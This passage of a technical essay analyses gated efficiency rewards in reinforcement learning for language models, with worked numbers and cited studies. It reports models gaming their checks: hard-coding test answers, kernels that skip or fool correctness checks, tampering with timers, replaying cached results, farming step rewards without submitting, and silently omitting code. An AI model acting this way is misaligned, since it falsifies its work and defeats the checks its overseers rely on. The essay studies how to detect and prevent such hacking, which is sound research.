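| Honest | Yes | Yes | 0.3 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Hard-coded | No | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Empty | No | No | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gate removes the reward for the empty program but leaves the hard-coded program's reward unchanged. If only correctness were rewarded, the honest and hard-coded programs would receive the same reward, and training would not favour either. The efficiency bonus gives the hard-coded program a higher reward than the honest one, so training favours it.

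GRPO turns this difference into a strong training signal. Suppose a group contains two programs that solve the problem and two hard-coded ones, and all four pass the tests. With a correctness reward alone, all four advantages are 0. The gated reward gives the hard-coded programs an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the model learns to hard-code instead of solving the problem. A smaller w doesn't help, because the weight cancels when every response passes.

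The gate worsens reward hacking only on problems that the model could have solved honestly. On a hard problem, if three honest attempts fail and one hard-coded program passes, that program gets an advantage of +1.73 with or without the bonus, because it is the only response that earns any reward.

Cheating seems to be more common on hard tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play text games with access to files containing planted ways to cheat, such as a hidden solution or a bug in the game's source code. Software detected each use, so no judge had to interpret the model's behaviour. They tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty, and most models cheated more as the games got harder. On the full benchmark, 12 models cheated in an average of 17.2% of runs, where a run was three consecutive games. Explicitly forbidding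 cheating reduced the rate but not to zero. The models had already finished training, so the results show what models already tend to do, not what a gated reward would teach them.

An efficiency bonus can sometimes favour honesty, because finding a loophole may take more steps than solving an easy problem. However, a model takes most of those steps before it first finds the loophole. In Roth and colleagues' longer runs of Wordle, a word-guessing game, models often played several games before they first cheated, and after that they nearly always cheated again.

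A check can also reject honest work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and Lynch (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where the agents could cheat. They found much higher rates of cheating on nine problems whose tests demanded one arbitrary answer out of several valid ones or contradicted the problem statement. An honest solution may earn nothing on such problems, with or without a gate, so making a check stricter helps only if honest solutions can meet the extra requirements.

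### Fast kernels that did no work

An early public case came in February 2025, when Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer. To write faster kernels, the system combined language models with evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps the best. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not verify the claimed speedups. The company then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and described the problem. If a search keeps the fastest programs that count as correct, a program that avoids the check can score higher than any program with real optimisations.

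METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar case. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's o3 model for a fast kernel. The model's program found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. A check that only compares outputs cannot detect this, because the output is correct.

The training runs in *Dr. Kernel* show that a gated reward still depends on how correctness is checked. Some programs contained a kernel but never called it, and seemed very fast because they skipped the real calculation. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a program as incorrect if none of its kernels ran. They trained the same model with and without this rule, using the same reward formula, and applied the rule when evaluating both. Progress stopped after about 50 steps without the rule but continued with it.

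Both runs include the speed bonus, so comparing them can't show how much of the cheating the bonus caused. Some of it would probably have happened without the bonus. AutoTriton, an earlier model, learned from a reward for correctness alone, and programs without the label that marks a kernel earned no reward. In Liu and colleagues' tests, about 10% of AutoTriton's answers on KernelBench's first level were still cheats.

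METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on what a check accepts. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR did not consider these figures robust, and they describe an evaluation rather than a training run. But training with the more lenient check would reward all of those cheats, and a gated efficiency bonus would give extra reward to the most efficient ones.

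### The limit that applies to every gate

Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. A change of policy may still alter one reward and leave the other the same. When all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically.

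The reason is easiest to see if a policy may toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two other policies throughout. If the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. We can rescale the rewards so that these two policies score 1 and 0. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst policy otherwise then scores 0.6 on both rewards. If another policy scored 0.7 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward, switching to it from the mixture would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. The same argument works whenever a policy's two scores differ, so they must always be equal, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

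Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to policies that choose each action afresh in each state. The theorem still holds when considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The exception is a finite list of policies, for which they show that some proxy is unhackable without being constant or ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. If they did, every reward would rank the policies in the same order, in the reverse order or all equally, so no such proxy would exist.

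When the check is perfect and the true objective is the success rate, a gated reward is hackable over the set of all policies, because it is not constant and it separates policies that succeed equally often. On a finite list of policies, it is unhackable if w is smaller than the smallest gap between two different success rates, because the average bonus is at most w and so cannot outweigh a difference in success rate.

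A flawed check removes even this protection. On a list containing only the honest, hard-coded and empty programs, the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and correctness alone gives 1, 1 and 0. This proxy wrongly ties the hard-coded program with the honest one but never reverses the true order, so it is unhackable on this list. Adding the gated bonus changes the rewards to 1.15, 1.50 and 0. The hard-coded program now ranks above the honest one, as it would for any positive w, so the proxy has become hackable.

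Rewarding correctness alone can still favor reward hacking. A policy that solves the problem honestly half the time and fails otherwise has true and measured rewards of 0.5, while the hard-coded program has a true reward of 0 but a measured reward of 1.

The theorem proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but training won't necessarily make it. Skalse and colleagues stress this and call their definition arguably too strict. They advise limiting which policies the model can reach or how far training optimises the proxy. Blocking a cheat limits the policies and stopping a run early limits the optimisation, but changing the formula that combines c and e does neither.

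### Real successes and false savings

Even if every pass is genuine, the model can still game the efficiency measure. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports the exploits found when an AI agent worked on a benchmark of GPU kernels. Runtime checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less numerical precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
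| Altering the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving results during the correctness check and replaying them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

Timer tampering, hidden work and replayed results account for 301 of the 589, just over half. These exploits falsify e, and a gate doesn't prevent them because it adds the full bonus once the output passes.

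Even without tampering, a model can shift costs to something e doesn't measure. Suppose e counts tokens, as in the maths example, and the model has a calculator tool. Answer B uses 300 tokens and earns 1.35 at w = 0.5. Another correct answer might use 100 tokens and a tool call that costs as much as 500 tokens. That answer earns 1.45 but costs the developer twice as much.

Cheng and colleagues identified a version of this problem in training that lets a model revise its kernel after seeing error messages. If the reward counts only the best version, the model can submit a careless first draft and rely on the feedback to fix it, though each extra round takes time and computation. Their reward therefore combines the first draft's score with the best score in the whole exchange and adds a bonus for success in the first two rounds.

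To discourage their model from rewriting only trivial parts, Liu and colleagues added a third gated term, the share of the running time spent in the model's own kernels. With this term and a filter that discarded most of the trivial attempts, many more kernels reached a 1.2-fold speedup. The new term needs monitoring too, because it can make a slower program score higher than a faster one. Liu and colleagues argue that the speed term still dominates, since the new term cannot exceed 1. But a trivial rewrite with a speedup of 1.05 scores about 2.05, while a program that runs at half the original's speed and spends 86% of its time in the model's kernels scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.86 = 2.36.

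Rewarding efficiency among correct answers can also make a model less accurate, even if it doesn't game the reward. Feng and colleagues trained their coding model on pairs of programs, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Some pairs contrasted right and wrong programs, and others contrasted fast and slow programs that were both right. The model solved 87.2% of one benchmark's problems when trained only on right-and-wrong pairs, but 74.7% when trained only on fast-and-slow pairs, below the 77.5% it solved before training. The preferred program in every pair was correct, but the fast-and-slow pairs contained no wrong programs for the model to learn to avoid.

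Pressure to be brief may also affect whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it gives the considerations that led to the answer. Arora and Zanette reported that their length discount made reasoning less faithful, but later experiments with the same discount found the opposite. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 maths problems, rewarding brevity only in correct answers, and also tested two other small models. They asked the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to one option. When an answer switched to the hinted option, they counted the reasoning as faithful if it used the hint as grounds for the answer.

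Faithful reasoning became more common as length pressure shortened the responses. Short responses are more faithful in general, but this explained only part of the increase. For Qwen3-4B under the strongest discount, about 59% of the increase remained after the experimenters accounted for length.

The two findings conflict mainly because the researchers measured different things. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words from the hint, so they also counted responses that mentioned the hint and then claimed to disregard it. When the later experimenters used that method, they largely reproduced the original figures. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the experimenters could not explain the increase, but their results give good reason to doubt that length pressure generally makes reasoning less faithful.

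The trained models did find shortcuts. Qwen3-4B's accuracy at counting the spelling mistakes in a long text fell from 94% to 84% after training with the discount. In half of its wrong answers, the trained model had checked whole paragraphs at a time instead of single words. In a programming task, a model trained under stronger pressure often left out existing code that it should have copied unchanged, with no sign of this in its reasoning. A check that tested only the edited part would have passed the result, and the model would have been rewarded for the omission.

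### What to add to the gate

Hidden tests are the usual defence against hard-coding, because a program that has stored the answers to the visible tests will fail on new inputs. But they don't stop a program that gets the right answers from the scoring system, and they don't detect a falsified timer. When Gabor and Lynch compared ways of detecting cheats, a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little.

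A stronger check can examine how a program gets its result as well as the output. Cheng and colleagues inspect the code and record which operations run. They fail any program that calls a forbidden library routine or has a suspiciously large speedup, even if its output is right. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) combines code analysis with a model judge. With these safeguards and a gated reward, the fine-tuned GPT-5 wrote correct kernels on the first attempt 77.0% of the time, up from 43.7%, and beat a standard compiler's speed on 21.8% of problems, up from 14.8%.

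A better efficiency measure also needs a better correctness check. Feng and colleagues measured efficiency by counting the processor instructions a program executed, and added inputs on which efficient and inefficient algorithms differ clearly. This improved efficiency, but they report that it can reduce correctness, especially where tests cover too little. The size of the effect is uncertain because their table lists identical results for two different starting models without the new inputs, which is probably a copying error.

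Thorough audits are expensive, so a developer may want to run them only on attempts that pass the ordinary check, and pay the efficiency bonus only afterwards. The penalty for a detected cheat then matters a great deal. Suppose again that w = 0.5, an honest success has e = 0.3 and a cheat has e = 1 and always passes the ordinary check. The table shows the share of cheats that the audit must catch before honest work earns more on average:

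| Treatment of a detected cheat | Honest attempts always succeed | Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the bonus but keeps the reward for passing | 70% | No share is enough |
| Scores 0, like an ordinary failure | 23% | 77% |
| Scores −1, below an ordinary failure | 14% | 46% |
| Scores 0, and no attempt earns an efficiency bonus | Any share above 0% | 70% |

Withholding only the bonus is a weak remedy, since a detected cheat still earns a full point for passing. In the rows where a detected cheat scores 0 and honest attempts always succeed, the efficiency bonus raises the necessary detection rate from almost nothing to 23%. These figures assume that the audit never rejects honest work and that its detection rate stays fixed. The second assumption is doubtful if the auditor is a language model that the model being trained can learn to fool.

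The last safeguard is a cap on e. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) stops rewarding speed beyond a 16-fold speedup, and *AMDKernelVault* effectively stops at a fourfold one. Tehrani and colleagues use a sigmoid, which levels off gradually. The usual reason is that timing errors can produce absurd speedups, but a cap also limits what a cheat can earn. The next table compares an honest kernel that is 1.2 times as fast as the baseline with a cheat that seems 100 times as fast and passes every check:

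| Reward | Honest kernel | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, without their cap | 2.20 | 101 |
| Liu and colleagues, with speedup capped at 3 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| *AMDKernelVault* | 1.43 | 2.90 |
| Tehrani and colleagues | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In all three capped designs, the cheat still earns between 1.7 and 2 times as much as the honest kernel. A cap restores the tie only if honest solutions also reach the cap. In the hard-coding example, capping e at 0.3 would give both programs 1.15, and GRPO would no longer favour the hard-coded one. But the model would then get no extra reward for making an honest program any faster.

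## What is lost when failures earn nothing

Giving every failure a score of 0 removes the reward for efficient but wrong answers. It also gives the same score to a near miss, a hopeless attempt that used up its whole budget, and an honest "I don't know", which a developer may have good reasons to treat differently.

### Groups without a success

When every response in a group fails, a gated reward gives the model nothing to learn from. With success rate p, a group of 8 contains no success with probability (1 − p)⁸. The table also gives larger groups:

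| Success rate | No success in 8 | No success in 16 | No success in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 17% | 3% | below 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

A reward for correctness alone has the same problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO and three related methods get no signal from a question when every attempt is wrong. Adding a length term supplies a signal, but it doesn't measure how close an attempt came to being correct, which is what the developer needs.

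That signal is hard to get from a model that never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded. Two of the methods they tried score each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of finishing correctly. That chance was zero before and after every step, so every step scored zero. When they estimated the chance with stronger models that could solve the task, at least half of the step scores were nonzero, but the trained model often ended up repeating characters. A method that encourages varied responses also failed.

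With no change to the reward, the model learned to solve the original graphs when it trained on an equal number of easier ones with five arms of five nodes, which it also learned to solve. Other easy graphs didn't help. With two-armed graphs, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. With arms only two nodes long, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. This is one puzzle and one small model, but it shows that an easier task helps only if it requires the same skill as the hard one.

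Developers can also raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins, which is called a warm start. Xie and colleagues ran a model on each candidate question four times and kept the questions it solved sometimes but not always. They then collected more attempts and fine-tuned on the most efficient success for each question. One of their models answered 2.9% of the questions in BrowseComp, a hard web-search test, before this step and 30.9% after it. Reinforcement learning with the gated reward then raised its score to 32.8%. If every training question had the same success rates as BrowseComp before and after the warm start, the share of 8-attempt groups with no success would have fallen from 79% to 5%. However, a question that the model solves once in a hundred attempts has only a 4% chance of passing the four-run filter, so this kind of warm start mostly skips the hardest questions.

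A third option is to give partial credit for a while and then withdraw it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks on which no attempt passed every test. Training on the all-or-nothing reward failed, and training on the share of tests passed soon stopped improving. Training on the share first and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward worked, although the model spent about 450 steps after the switch with fewer than 1% of its programs passing everything. A developer who stopped the run at step 400 would have concluded that the method had failed. (A reward stuck at zero may also be a bug, and Verma recommends checking the code that extracts the answer.)

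### Partial credit below every success

Partial credit that lasts throughout training needs a limit, or a failure can earn more than a success. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, work out the limit for agents that answer questions with web searches and other tools. Before training, a judge model reads one successful attempt at each task. It estimates a reference budget B, the number of tool calls the task should need, and writes a checklist of the evidence an agent has to find. The reward for an attempt is

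[c + (1 − c)·b·coverage] · [1 + λ·tanh(γ·(1 − u))].

Coverage is the share of the checklist that the attempt found, and b sets the most that a failure can earn for it. The second bracket is the efficiency factor. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the factor always lies between 1 − λ and 1 + λ, and γ sets how steeply it changes. The attempt's cost, u, is

u = (tool calls + repeated calls) / B + (1 − coverage).

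A repeated call therefore counts twice, and an attempt that finds none of the evidence pays for one extra budget.

A failure earns the most when it has full coverage and the highest efficiency factor, which gives b·(1 + λ). A success earns the least when its efficiency factor is lowest, which gives 1 − λ. Every success outscores every failure if

b·(1 + λ) < 1 − λ, which means b < (1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

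At λ = 0.5, the limit on b is 1/3. Ye and colleagues use values up to 0.30, so a failure earns at most 0.45 and a success at least 0.50. Letting efficiency change the reward more leaves less room for partial credit, so the limit would be 0.67 at λ = 0.2 and only 0.11 at λ = 0.8.

This keeps the margin but loses another property of a gate, because a failure with some coverage now earns more if it uses fewer calls. The margin also applies only to single attempts, not to a policy's average reward. Suppose b = 0.30, γ = 0.67 and the budget is 4 calls. A quick policy finds all the evidence in 2 calls, answers carelessly and always fails, which earns 0.35. A thorough policy finds the same evidence but makes 8 calls, earning 0.71 when it succeeds and 0.21 when it fails. It averages more than the quick policy only if it succeeds more than 27% of the time. With b = 0, it would average more at any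 success rate above zero. Partial credit therefore lets efficiency partly compensate for failure again, on the same hard questions that partial credit is meant to help with.

Ye and colleagues also deal with all-failure groups by adding the known successful attempt to every group of eight. If all eight of the model's own attempts make no calls and fail, each earns 0 and gets an advantage of −0.35, while the added success gets +2.83. When the added attempt scores below the group's average, as it usually does because it is long, they set its advantage to zero so that the model doesn't learn to avoid it.

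The user chooses between two settings by adding a "low" or "high" effort tag to the prompt. During training, an extra call near the budget costs 2.25 times as much under the low tag. The table gives the success rate and average number of tool calls on 165 questions from GAIA, a test of long tasks that need several tools. OTC-PO is the earlier method that multiplies correctness by a score for tool economy:

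| Model size | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% / 8.3 | 28.1% / 4.1 | 31.9% / 5.0 | 31.9% / 7.6 |
| 9 billion | 40.2% / 8.3 | 40.6% / 5.0 | 39.8% / 3.4 | 43.8% / 4.4 |
| 27 billion | 51.3% / 10.7 | 52.1% / 5.6 | 57.4% / 5.2 | 54.7% / 6.1 |

CARE-PO improved accuracy and reduced calls in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, it cut calls by 59% with no significant change in accuracy. However, the effort tags do not reliably trade more calls for higher accuracy, since the largest model did better at low effort.

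The results are worse on four other sets of questions, most of which need only two steps. The 9-billion model lost accuracy on all four at both effort settings. On one of them, 2Wiki, it fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at high effort and 63.2% at low effort. OTC-PO also lost accuracy on 2Wiki, but at this model size it scored best on all four sets by Ye and colleagues' own combined measure of success and calls. The larger and smaller models had no significant losses. Ye and colleagues suggest that short questions involve few unnecessary calls to remove, and the 9-billion model had cut its calls the most.

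With the 27-billion-parameter model, OTC-PO drifted towards using no tools. After step 300, it averaged 0.01 calls per attempt, so the table uses an earlier version. A longer run ended the same way, and its success rate on the training questions also fell. OTC-PO compares each attempt with the fewest calls in any successful attempt in the group, so the standard tightens as the model uses fewer calls. CARE-PO's budgets are fixed, and its longer run levelled off at about three calls. But CARE-PO also had a checklist and a successful example for every task, while OTC-PO had neither. Ye and colleagues didn't train versions of CARE-PO without the partial credit or the added example, so their results can't show which part prevented the drift.

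### Credit for single steps

Agents that work over many turns offer more places to give credit. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software. At the end of a run, the agent earns:

- 10 if its patch passes the tests
- 0 if the patch fails them
- −1 if it submits an empty patch
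- −2 if it never submits

Each turn can also earn up to 0.4 for a well-formed command that runs and uses a suitable tool. If these step rewards are simply added to the outcome reward, 30 turns at the full 0.4 earn 12, minus 2 for not submitting a patch. The total of 10 equals what a working patch earns before its own step rewards.

The model trained on the sum learned to do roughly that, running the same text-search command repeatedly until it reached the turn limit. The share of runs that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4% in 100 training steps, while the total reward kept rising.

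The alternative, gated reward accumulation, counts the step rewards only if the final outcome is good enough. In the main experiment, that meant submitting a non-empty patch, whether or not it worked. The printed formula would also exclude patches that fail the tests, but the description and the comparison of thresholds fit the looser rule. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 training steps, then fell to 80.6% by step 100.

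The gate prevented the collapse, but the agent didn't get better at fixing bugs. It solved 0.2% of the tasks both before and after training. The share of runs that ended in a submission rose by 46 percentage points, while the share that changed any code rose by only 3, so the proportion of submissions containing a change fell from 41% to 24%. The likely reason is that the outcome score gives one point more for submitting an empty patch than for submitting nothing.

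Sun and colleagues also varied the gate's condition. With no gate, submissions fell to zero. The model improved more slowly when the gate required a working patch than when it required only a submission. An easier milestone therefore gives the model more signal to learn from, but it is also another proxy that the model can satisfy without doing the task.

*CaPtain* (2026), a paper on robot agents, uses a safer form of step credit on its eight hard tasks. Each stage, such as lifting an object at least 5 cm, is rewarded only once, so the robot can't collect points by repeating a stage the way the boat did in the lagoon.

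### The price of a failed attempt

A gated reward also ignores the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a solved task is worth 1, an attempt costs 0.1 and the model succeeds 2% of the time. Over 100 attempts, the developer gains 2 and spends 10, an average loss of 0.08 per attempt. But the gated reward for trying still averages at least 0.02, compared with 0 for giving up immediately. Training therefore favours trying whenever the success rate is above zero, even though the developer loses money when it is below 10%.

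If the developer's real objective is value minus cost, switching from giving up to trying meets the definition of reward hacking, because it raises the gated reward from 0 to 0.02 but lowers the true reward from 0 to −0.08.

Someone who sees efficiency as a tie-breaker can reply that training should raise the 2% if the model keeps trying. Some successes, such as a new proof, are also worth far more than any number of failed attempts. The developer can decide separately which tasks are worth attempting.

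Someone who cares about efficiency can reply that failed attempts account for many of the calls a model makes. Before training, Ye and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model reached the 20-call limit on 15.6% of its GAIA attempts and answered nearly all of those wrongly. Those attempts accounted for 3.1 of its average 8.3 calls per question, and reducing them produced more than half of CARE-PO's reduction in calls at low effort.

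A gate shortens some failures indirectly, as the brevity experiments showed, but penalizing failures has a separate effect. When Ye and colleagues removed the penalty for missing evidence, successful attempts still averaged 2.61 calls and the success rate hardly changed, but failed attempts rose from 3.97 calls to 4.90. *CaPtain* penalized every movement, in both successful and failed episodes, after training had raised the number of movements per request in failed episodes from 0.78 to 1.39.

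Another solution is to leave the reward alone and stop hopeless runs from outside. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small models to predict from an agent's last three actions whether a programming run would fail. The monitor checks the run after the fifth action and after every third one from then on, and it ends the run if the predicted risk is too high. They tested it on two sets of software tasks, with the threshold chosen to stop at most about 5% of successful runs in separate calibration data:

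| Tasks | Agent | Successful runs kept | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | −30.6% |

In the third row, the monitor ended 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded (28%) and cut the cost per solved task by 24%. Its threshold was meant to stop only 5% of successful runs, but it transferred badly. A developer who puts success first would turn this monitor off, while one who counts cost per solved task would keep it.

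The monitor has to be cheap. Claude Opus 5 was better at predicting which runs would fail, but using it as the monitor on SWE-bench Verified raised the cost per solved task by 35%. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) fixes the share of successful runs that a monitor may stop, then maximizes the number of failures caught within that limit. This suits a developer who puts success first, provided the limit holds on new tasks.

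Simple rules can work too. The research agent in *Phronix* (2026) starts with three attempts at a task and gets more, up to five in total, if it reaches a new step of its plan or fails in a new way. Two identical failures in a row end the task.

According to *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recognised that their search results were useless but mostly kept searching. Search-R1, a search agent trained with a reward for the final outcome, had not learned to stop either. The paper recommends that the software running the agent count the useless results and stop the search, though this sometimes ends the search just before a source recovers.

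### Paying for "I don't know"

A gated reward scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than stopping whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that right-or-wrong grading is part of the reason language models make confident false statements, and they proposed penalising errors more than abstentions.

This takes a third outcome level. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −k. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − k·(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 when

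p > k/(1 + k).

At k = 1 the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and at k = 9 if it is more than 90% sure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests k = 1 for homework help and k = 100, a threshold of 99%, for medical diagnosis.

A developer can combine this with a gate by letting right answers earn 1 + w·e and keeping the rewards for wrong answers and abstentions constant. The bonus lowers the confidence threshold for answering to k/(1 + k + w·e). With k = 1 and w = 0.5, the model should give a fully efficient answer if it is more than 40% sure, so the developer has to raise k to 1.5 to return the threshold to 50%.

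We can also write the three levels as 1 for right, *a* for "I don't know" and 0 for wrong. Without an efficiency bonus, the model should then answer only if *p* is above *a*. In the example where an attempt costs 0.1, setting *a* = 0.1 gives the threshold the developer wants, and the model gives up on the task with a 2% success rate. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) rewards abstention like this and lets the model quit partway through its reasoning. But its reward for quitting is the same after 50 tokens as after 5,000, so that reward alone doesn't penalize quitting late.

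Training can distort these thresholds. If a group contains seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65 however small its reward a is, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reward's size. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. It also reports that a fixed three-level reward leads to too much abstention early on and then to a collapse that the model doesn't recover from.

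*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cancellation in groups where the model almost always abstains. A single answer among seven abstentions gets an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty. The confidence threshold for answering is then 50%, even if the developer chose a penalty of k = 4.5 to set it at 82%.

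They also found a collapse that doesn't depend on this division. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten steps, its median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it still got at least 94% of them right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, which shows that it had been applying what it learned from the hard questions to all of them. A penalty for drifting away from the original model should have reversed the collapse, but they prove that its effect fades together with the reward signal as the probability of answering approaches zero. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The average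 reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, so the model appears to be improving on the training curve.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that a moderate reward for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Che and colleagues say their findings don't contradict earlier successes that used k = 1. The cancellation does no harm in those cases because the intended threshold is already 50%, and the collapse occurs only when answering every question in the training set loses points.

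Some designs vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. In *TIAR* (2026), this reward falls from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) initially sets it to 1 minus the model's estimated success rate, then adjusts it during training if the model abstains too much or too little. Before that adjustment, both designs still favour answering above a success rate of 50% and abstaining below it. A developer who needs a different threshold has to change the formula.

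Che and colleagues' solution is to make the model answer every question during training and also report a confidence r between 0 and 1. The reward is

α·c + 1 − (c − r)².

The squared term is lowest on average when r equals the true chance of being right. When the model is in use, the developer sets a threshold on r, and the software replaces answers below it with "I don't know". The weight α must be greater than 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 earns 1, so training would reward the first model for getting worse. With α = 2, the same two models earn 1.39 and 1.

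In experiments with α = 2, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The experiments used a simple added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether a model that states its confidence in words would do as well.

This reward can also include a gated efficiency bonus, as α·c·(1 + w·e) + 1 − (c − r)². A failure earns at most 1 and a success at least α, so at α = 2 every success outscores every failure by at least 1. Failures earn nothing for efficiency, and because the bonus doesn't depend on r, it gives the model no reason to misreport its confidence. Che and colleagues did not train with an efficiency bonus, so this combination is untested.
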